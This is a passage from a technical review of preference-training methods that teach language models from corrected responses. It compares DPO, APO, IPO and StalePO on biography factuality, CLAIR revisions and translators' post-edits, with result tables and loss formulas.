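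Kang and colleagues ran almost the same experiment for EVER and got the opposite result. Training their model to prefer biographies written with search results raised its score from 36.8% to 50.2%. The most likely reason is that EVER tested on the people it had trained on, while *FLAME* trained on 500 people and tested on 183 others. Preference training may therefore teach a model facts about the people in its training data while making it less reliable about everyone else. However, the starting models also differed, since EVER used a version of Llama 2 that Meta had already trained for chat.

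FenCE's corrected pairs are closer to the case at issue, and they did not cause this kind of damage. In the run without deletion or sampled pairs, the model corrected the false claims it revised whether or not it seemed to know the facts. The number of false claims on new people still fell from 17.16 to 14.42. Correcting the model's own draft probably brings in fewer facts the model doesn't know than writing a biography from retrieved documents, which could explain the difference.

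Later studies add to the concern but don't settle it. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that after learning a new fact, a model also becomes more likely to give the answer's words in irrelevant contexts. Chaduvula and colleagues found that standard DPO often increased hallucinations, such as from 18.2% to 23.8% for Qwen2-7B. They attribute this to preference labels that reward fluent, confident answers regardless of accuracy, so the result isn't evidence about unknown facts. Their factuality-aware loss reduced hallucination rates in all seven models they tested.

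### What deletion adds

Deleting claims that the model didn't seem to know raised FenCE's share of true claims from 64.37% to 65.41%. Each biography had 0.37 more true claims and 0.30 fewer false ones on average. The gain is smaller than the rough standard error of 1.2 points, so it doesn't establish that deletion is better than correction. Xie and colleagues report that deletion stayed ahead when they varied the number of top-scoring versions used as chosen responses. That makes the gain less likely to be a fluke of one training run, but all these comparisons use the same test set.

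The gain also gives little evidence of why deletion might help. If deletion had taught the model to leave out uncertain details, the biographies should have become shorter or vaguer, but the average number of claims was almost the same with deletion (31.2) as without it (31.1). The full method did make the model somewhat more cautious, as it wrote less about obscure people and more about famous ones, and declined more often to write about people it didn't recognise. But Xie and colleagues compared it with the original model and an SFT model, not with the version that corrected everything, so this caution may have come from the sampled pairs rather than from deletion.

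A stronger test would compare the two treatments only on claims where the model answers "unknown", since the method handles all other claims the same way. It would also check whether the model knows the correct fact, which FenCE's question does not.

Removing more errors from the training data also stopped helping after the third round of revision. The chosen biographies became more accurate with each round, but the trained model's score on new people levelled off. Training may carry over to other people by teaching the model which kinds of detail are generally safe to include, and a few rounds of correction may be enough for that.

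### Online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning also avoids the problem of unknown facts, because the model writes every response it trains on and no corrector adds facts from outside. However, the model can learn to produce a correct claim only if it already produces that claim sometimes.

By 2026, this had become a standard approach to compare against. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, uses two versions of it as baselines for long answers. Chen and colleagues, whose comparison with DPO came up earlier, reward each response as follows:

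$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $F$ is the number of true claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. The last term adds a bonus of $\mu$ if a judge model prefers the response to one from the original model. This bonus discourages answers that are true but irrelevant. In an early run, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes wrote a little about him and then listed facts about immigration law.

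Their main model used the accuracy and relevance terms but set $\lambda$ to zero. On biographies, 47.1% of its claims were true, compared with 46.6% for DPO on sampled-and-verified pairs and 25.9% for the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also made more true claims than the DPO model (14.8 against 12.1). Across six benchmarks, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's 54.4% of the time, compared with 37.8% for DPO.

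Much of that advantage came from the reward rather than from online training. Chen and colleagues had ranked the DPO pairs by accuracy alone. When they ran online training with only the accuracy term, the judge preferred the answers 43.5% of the time, and the share of true claims was 69.7%, against 67.8% for DPO. Online training still did better than DPO in this closer comparison, but by much less.

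*RLAC* (2025) combines online training with a search for the model's errors. A second model, the critic, picks the claim in a biography that is most likely to be false, and an external checker tests only that claim. DPO then trains the model to prefer biographies that pass over those that fail, and the results are also used to train the critic. After training on 120 people, Qwen3-8B reached a FActScore of 88.9% on eight-sentence biographies of 50 others. Checking every claim, as Tian and colleagues do, gave 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. Both methods used several rounds of DPO, so the comparison shows the effect of checking fewer claims, not of training online instead of offline. Like a corrector, the critic finds a likely error in each response, but the loss uses only whether the response passed or failed.

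Checking takes a lot of computation in online training because every new response needs a score. Chen and colleagues cut the time per response from two minutes to under five seconds, using 32 GPUs to run the checking models. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward that requires no web searches and takes about two seconds per response, compared with 10.6 seconds for FActScore. Corrected pairs need checking only once, before training starts, although someone must also write the corrections.

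An independent reproduction casts doubt on the size of the gains from either kind of training. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published methods, including *FLAME* and Chen and colleagues' online method, and tested each one on the same four datasets. Apart from two results on long answers, no method was significantly better than the original model, and online and offline training performed similarly.

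The test put Chen and colleagues' method at a particular disadvantage. When Amatya and colleagues tried to repeat the original experiment, they had the resources for only a tenth of the published training, and the share of true claims in biographies rose by just 1.1 points. They acknowledge that this can't show what the full training would do. They had more success reproducing *FLAME* at its original size of 70 billion parameters. Their model scored 54.2% on biographies, above the published 47.9%, but its answers were less helpful than reported.

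They also found that common factuality scores give credit for true claims that don't answer the question. After training with Chen and colleagues' reward, 36% of the model's biographies contained such claims. For all the methods that gave long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered the share of claims that were true by 4 to 15 points. FenCE's results could have the same weakness, because they are based on counts of true and false claims, regardless of relevance.

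## CLAIR and StalePO: when the revised response is better or worse than the model

The biography experiments varied the pairs but mostly kept the same loss, DPO. Whether DPO suits a set of pairs depends partly on how the chosen response compares with what the model would write unaided. Training should make the chosen response more likely if it is better, but doing so could lower the model's quality if it is worse, even though the chosen response is better than the rejected one.

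Two experiments each compared several losses on their own set of revised responses, although neither is mainly about factual errors. For CLAIR, a method from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo revised a weaker model's answers. A loss that raises the probability of the chosen response did much better than DPO on one test and slightly better on another. In *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026), the chosen responses were translators' corrections of an old system's output, and the model being trained was already better than those corrections in most respects. DPO had no measurable effect, while a loss that lowers the probability of both responses improved the model substantially.

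### What GPT-4-turbo changed

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. GPT-4-turbo then wrote the revisions described earlier, with instructions to copy everything that needed no correction. The researchers used each revision as the chosen response and Llama's original answer as the rejected one. They discarded revisions that changed the length too much, leaving about 29,000 pairs.

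They also built three comparison datasets from the same prompts. Word overlap is the Jaccard similarity of the two responses in a pair, and edit distance is counted in characters.

| Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response | Word overlap | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4-turbo's revision | Llama's answer | 43% | 1,108 |
| Sampled | Better of two Llama answers | Worse of the two | 39% | 1,258 |
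| Other models | Better of two answers by other models | Worse of the two | 18% | 1,203 |
| Stronger Preferred | New answer by GPT-4-turbo | Llama's answer | 24% | 1,607 |

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that CLAIR's pairs differ least "by a wide margin", which is true of word overlap in the last two rows but not of the sampled pairs.

The paper's example shows why the revisions differ so much from the answers. A user asked how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" was to a table of five restaurants. Llama wrote that two of the five were in Paris, then gave the right number, three, in its next point. A minimal correction would have changed one digit. GPT-4-turbo corrected the number but also rewrote both points and added a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital".

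CLAIR's pairs therefore mix corrections with changes of style, so the results can't isolate the effect of changing only a false date. They are still evidence of how different losses behave when the chosen response comes from a stronger author but follows the outline of the model's own answer.

### APO-zero and APO-down

DPO can lower the chosen response's probability while it widens the gap. The losses that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call anchored preference optimization (APO) also specify which way each response should move. The researchers tested two:

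$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\,\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y_l)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y_w)\big) - \sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, which suits chosen responses that are better than the model's own. APO-down lowers the probability of both responses, especially the rejected one, which suits chosen responses that are worse than the model's own.

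These directions are tendencies, not guarantees. At the first training step, APO-zero pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal force, as DPO does, but half as hard. It therefore gives no extra protection against likelihood displacement until later in training. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that the log probability of the chosen response has fallen by 20 and that of the rejected one by 40. DPO still pushes both with equal force, but APO-zero pushes the chosen response up about six times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down, because the logistic function is steepest at zero and the rejected response has moved further from zero.

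With APO-down, the two terms for the chosen response cancel at the first step, so training only pushes the rejected response down. Once a gap opens between the two responses, training also pushes the chosen response down.

In DPO, the terms for the words before the first edit cancel out. APO-down's first step instead makes those words less likely, because it lowers the probability of the whole rejected response, including the true part. In the APO-zero example above, the net effect is to make the shared opening more likely, much as an added likelihood term would.

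APO-zero also appears outside the original experiment. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, describes a general loss that includes a length-normalised version of it, and *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) considers it for generating speech.

### Results on two sets of questions

The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, drawn from existing benchmarks. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used two versions with different questions, dated June and August 2024. Before training, Llama scored 41.45% on the first and 40.5% on the second. The researchers trained for 18 passes over each dataset and tested the model after every pass. They also used AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares whole answers and a statistical adjustment is meant to remove the judge's bias toward long ones.

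The table shows changes in percentage points. "Best" is the highest of the 18 results and "mean" is their average.

| Pairs and loss | June best | June mean | August best | August mean | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR, DPO | +0.55 | −1.68 | +5.05 | +2.77 | +2.65 |
| CLAIR, APO-zero | +7.65 | +2.93 | +5.95 | +4.39 | +5.08 |
| CLAIR, APO-down | −1.05 | −5.22 | −1.20 | −3.61 | −6.30 |
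| Sampled, DPO | +4.00 | +0.56 | +5.20 | +2.71 | +4.98 |
| Sampled, APO-zero | +4.65 | +0.02 | +5.35 | +2.19 | +5.51 |
| Sampled, APO-down | +3.65 | +1.60 | +4.25 | +3.06 | +7.63 |
| Stronger Preferred, DPO | −5.00 | −6.94 | −3.10 | −4.40 | −2.89 |
| Stronger Preferred, APO-zero | −1.70 | −2.72 | −4.85 | −12.02 | +0.89 |
| Stronger Preferred, SFT | +2.45 | +0.49 | +5.05 | +2.73 | +6.99 |

On the June questions, whether CLAIR's pairs helped depended on the loss. Training on them with DPO raised Llama's score by at most 0.55 points and lowered it by 1.68 on average, while training with APO-zero raised it by at most 7.65 points and by 2.93 on average. The best APO-zero result closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4-turbo.

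The differences were smaller on the August questions. DPO's best result was 0.90 points below APO-zero's, and its average was 1.62 points lower. If D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had used only this version, they would have found a modest advantage for APO-zero and almost none for revisions over sampled pairs.

Some of the June difference is probably noise. That version has 988 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and picking the best of 18 results on the test itself inflates the maximum. The averages avoid this selection, and APO-zero's is higher on both versions. SFT on the revisions gained less than one point at best in June and 2.70 in August. APO-zero gained more, so the rejected answers did contribute to its improvement.

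On AlpacaEval, sampled pairs gained 7.63 points with APO-down and 5.51 with APO-zero, both more than the 5.08 from CLAIR's best loss. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust MixEval-Hard more because it has known answers, and they question whether AlpacaEval's length adjustment works for a model whose answers are almost always longer than the baseline's. That objection applies most strongly to the SFT model in the last row, whose answers grew by about 1,900 characters. Training on sampled pairs with APO-down added only about 390 characters, fewer than the 520 added by CLAIR with APO-zero.

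The breakdown by source is more relevant to factual errors. The best CLAIR model's accuracy on 267 trivia questions from TriviaQA rose from 34.3% to 49.2%, while the best model trained on sampled pairs reached 42.4%. TriviaQA accounts for about 4 of the 7.65 points. But the CLAIR model's accuracy on 231 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. Revisions of general answers are unlikely to have taught the model many of the facts in TriviaQA. It more likely became better at producing facts it already knew, or at phrasing them in a way the grading model accepted.

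### Revision or a stronger author?

CLAIR's chosen responses differ from sampled ones in that GPT-4-turbo wrote them and based them on Llama's own answers. The Stronger Preferred dataset separates these two differences, because GPT-4-turbo wrote its chosen responses without seeing Llama's answers.

Training on these pairs lowered the model's score on the June questions with every preference loss, even though a stronger model wrote the preferred answers. The best result with APO-zero was 1.70 points below the untrained model and more than nine points below CLAIR. SFT on the new answers raised the score by up to 2.45 points in June and 5.05 in August, so the drop came from contrasting them with Llama's answers rather than from the new answers themselves.

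D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this result to the many irrelevant differences between two independently written texts, which a preference loss can exploit. The result is the best evidence in their study that revising an answer makes a better pair than replacing it. It is also consistent with *FLAME*'s pilot study, where whole new biographies did harm.

Another explanation could be that a new answer by GPT-4-turbo is presumably more off-policy, or further from the model's own language, than a revision. The researchers' measurements on 100 held-out pairs from each dataset count somewhat against this. In both datasets, Llama gave the chosen responses much lower probabilities than the rejected ones, and training changed the two sets of probabilities in similar ways. Even after training on CLAIR's pairs, the original answers remained more probable than the revisions. The model improved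 anyway, so it can benefit from a correction without becoming likely to write it.

In the same measurements, DPO changed the probabilities much as APO-zero did early in training, but later lowered them as APO-down did. On CLAIR's pairs, lowering them moved the model away from good answers, and APO-down, which does this by design, gave the worst results.

The evidence was weaker for the opposite case, where the chosen response is worse than the model's own. In the dataset of other models' answers, about 80% of the chosen responses came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. APO-down gave the best results there, as the theory predicts, but it beat DPO by at most 1.60 points in June and 0.50 in August.

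### Edits that fix only part of a response

A correction can improve a response and still leave it well short of a good one. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simulated users who edited a model's summaries and emails. Some users applied every preference on a list, such as a question-and-answer format or a brief style, while others applied only some of them at a time.

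The researchers used the edited text as the chosen response and the model's own text as the rejected one. They then measured how much a thorough user still had to edit, using edit distance relative to response length.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
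| SFT on the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

SFT did much worse on summaries when the edits were partial, because it trained the model to reproduce half-improved text. DPO did not depend on complete edits, but training with thorough edits left the summaries needing more editing than before. Combining the two was by far the best choice for summaries but had no advantage for emails. Models trained with DPO, alone or with SFT, also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers cut off the repetition before scoring.

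These edits concern taste, but a factual corrector who finds only half of the errors creates the same situation.

### Translators' corrections as preference pairs

Translation agencies routinely have translators correct machine translations before publication. The corrected versions, called post-edits, usually serve only as new reference translations, and the agencies discard the machine's versions. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, kept both versions as a preference pair, with the post-edit as the chosen response. They argue that this preference is more reliable than a ranking because the editor wrote the post-edit to improve on the machine's version.

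They used 7,000 translations from English to German and 9,290 from English to Russian, all by earlier systems, to train Tower Base, a multilingual language model. The rejected responses were therefore another system's errors, as in the experiments that trained LLaVA on corrections of Muffin's text. The loss was IPO, a relative of DPO that stops widening the gap at a fixed size:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

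The table gives scores from XCOMET-XXL, a model that estimates translation quality, without using reference translations.

| Translations | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Old system's output | 94.47 | 91.35 |
| Translators' post-edits | 97.01 | 93.78 |
| Tower Base before training | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| SFT on the post-edits | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| IPO | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| SFT, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 |
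| SFT, then IPO with a likelihood term | 97.57 | 94.76 |

SFT followed by preference training, the recipe OPA-DPO also uses, worked best in both languages. The limits of IPO alone were clearest in Russian, where Tower Base often translated its instructions instead of the text. Training it to widen the gap between two translations did little to teach it the task.

In German, Tower Base was already slightly better than the old system but still clearly worse than the post-edits. The corrections were therefore still a good target for the new model, even though they had been made for the old one.

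Berger and colleagues also measured how training changed the probabilities of the uncorrected translations and their post-edits. In German, IPO alone made both less likely. SFT on the post-edits made both more likely, even though it never used the uncorrected translations. In Russian, SFT raised the probability of the uncorrected translations more than that of the post-edits. Yao and colleagues found the same with clinical notes. In German, only the methods that combined SFT with a preference loss made the post-edits more likely while keeping the probability of the uncorrected translations near or below where it started.

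They suggest that a fixed gap may be wrong for pairs that overlap to different degrees. If two translations share a long opening, the whole gap has to come from the few remaining words. IPO would require as large a gap for a biography with one corrected date as for a complete rewrite.

### When the correction is worse than the model

StalePO deals with the next stage, when the new model has surpassed the post-edits too. Dhaipule and colleagues work on translation at Amazon, where collecting new post-edits for every new model would cost too much. They call a preference stale if the chosen response is better than the new model's output on a few aspects of quality and worse on the rest.

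Their new model was GPT-OSS 120B, and the data came from earlier translation systems. For Hindi, they used another language model to select about 24,000 post-edits that made the style more conversational or fixed the punctuation. For Turkish, they kept all 10,000.

The translators stayed close to the old system's output, which they were editing. On the Hindi training data, turning that output into the post-edit took about 43 word-level edits per 100 words, compared with 52 for GPT-OSS's output. The post-edit was closer to the old system's version in 55% of segments and closer to GPT-OSS's in 24%. A minimal correction should stay close to the original, but as a result the chosen response keeps most of the old system's vocabulary and sentence structure.

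StalePO combines three components in one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StalePO}} = \sigma\big(\tilde r(y_w)\big) - \sigma\big(\tilde r(y_w) - \tilde r(y_l)\big) + \lambda \max\big(0, -\Delta(y_b)\big)$$

$$\tilde r(y) = \beta\Big[\Delta(y) + \alpha \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The first two terms are APO-down with a modified score, $\tilde r$. They train the model to move away from both old translations, and further from the uncorrected one. The model can learn the direction of the translator's changes without imitating the corrected translation.

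The term with $\lambda$ is an anchor that adds a penalty if $y_b$, a translation GPT-OSS wrote before training, becomes less likely than it was before training. DPO-Positive uses a similar penalty to keep the chosen response from becoming less likely, but StalePO applies it to the model's own translation because that is the best of the three texts in most respects.

The remaining component is the sum inside $\tilde r$. At each position in a translation, it measures how far the policy's next-token predictions have moved from the reference model's, across the whole vocabulary. Because training pushes the scores down, it also discourages large changes in these predictions. Sequence-level losses use only the total probability of a text, so they don't limit where the lost probability goes.

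### What StalePO gained and lost

Dhaipule and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge each translation on seven aspects, including style, fluency, accuracy and terminology. Their main measure is the share of 5,000 test segments that pass all seven checks. They report only percentage-point changes from the untrained model, because company policy prevents them from publishing the actual rates.

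| Training (English to Hindi) | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | All seven checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the post-edits | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| DPO | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| DPO with the anchor | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| DPO with the token-level term | +1.4 | +1.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| APO-down | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| APO-down with the anchor | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +7.4 |
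| StalePO | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 |

DPO changed almost nothing, while StalePO raised the share that passed every check by 14.9 points. Professional translators who assessed 2,000 Hindi segments found a gain of 13.8 points. In Turkish, where the old data was unfiltered, StalePO gained 4.6 points and DPO lost 0.2.

Dhaipule and colleagues describe the three components as jointly necessary, but the table doesn't quite support this, since APO-down with the anchor achieved half of the full gain without the token-level term. They also don't report a run that combines the anchor and the token-level term with ordinary DPO. The anchor does seem essential, because removing it from StalePO left the results close to the untrained model's.

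Surprisingly, the model changed much more with a term meant to keep it near its starting point. The choice of checkpoint may partly explain this. The researchers stopped each run based on validation results, and without the term the model drifted steadily away from its own translations, so they may have had to stop those runs before the model had learned much.

Accuracy, which covers additions, omissions and mistranslations, is the closest of the seven checks to factual correctness. It fell by 5.4 points, or by 3.5 in the translators' assessment. Most of the fall in the translators' assessment came from minor errors where the model left words untranslated, while omissions and mistranslations hardly changed. The selected post-edits favoured simple, conversational language, and the model simplified too much. In Turkish, where the post-edits weren't selected this way, accuracy rose by 1.0 point.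 StalePO therefore shows that old corrections can still teach a model style, but it doesn't show that they can still teach accuracy.

The old post-edits were also poor references for testing. The Hindi output's BLEU score, which counts phrases shared with a reference translation, rose from 37.4 to 45.8 with SFT and fell to 36.4 with StalePO. The all-checks measure gave the opposite order. The evaluation of clinical summaries had a similar weakness.

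### How factual corrections age

Both responses in a corrected pair can lose their value when developers replace the model that wrote the rejected one. The new model may no longer make the error, and the pair then works much like one with an injected error. The chosen response may also be worse than what the new model produces, as probably happened when Llama 2 and LLaVA-1.6 were trained on corrections of weaker models' text.

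Old pairs can still be useful. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that DPO can improve a model even when both responses come from weaker models. DPO on such pairs raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, while SFT on the same chosen responses lowered it to 56.1. They argue that DPO learns from the difference in quality between the two responses, so the chosen response doesn't have to be better than the model's own.

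In another experiment, they trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer answers by a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to answers by one with 1.5 billion. The larger Qwen model scored only 15.7 on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, while Tülu scored 29.6 before training and 31.7 after. Preferring the answers of a less knowledgeable model therefore didn't make Tülu forget facts. Its average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. When the chosen answers came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was much weaker than Tülu, the average reached only 59.3.

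This seems to conflict with StalePO, where DPO gained nothing from old pairs. The size of the difference between the responses may explain the conflict. Geng and colleagues found that gains grew with the difference in quality up to a point, and their pairs were separate answers by models of different sizes. A post-edit is only a somewhat better version of the same translation, and a biography with one corrected date differs from the original even less. Geng and colleagues did not test human edits of weak models' outputs, which they leave to future work.

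StalePO's loss is a poor substitute for fresh factual corrections because it avoids promoting the chosen response. In the Wollstonecraft example, the first step of APO-down would lower the logit of "1796" by 0.40, raise that of a third date with a probability of 0.20 by 0.20, and raise that of the correct "1792" by only 0.02, all multiplied by the same factor. A formal phrase has many acceptable alternatives, whereas most alternatives to a wrong date are also wrong. The method would work better if the new model already gave "1792" a high probability, but then there would be little to correct.

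Fresh corrections are the safer choice when developers can collect them. Yakovleva and colleagues' model, for example, did better when they collected new edits during training. Human corrections are harder to renew. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (2025) reports that, for language pairs other than English to German, even the existing post-edits were too few for training.

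The facts behind a correction usually remain true after the pair is no longer useful for training. For example, *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* will always have been published in 1792. If developers keep each checked claim with its evidence, they can give the same prompt to a new model, compare its answer with the stored fact, and build a new pair only if the model still gets it wrong. The new answer may contain other errors that nobody has checked, but developers would not have to repeat the fact-checking, which took the most work in the old correction.
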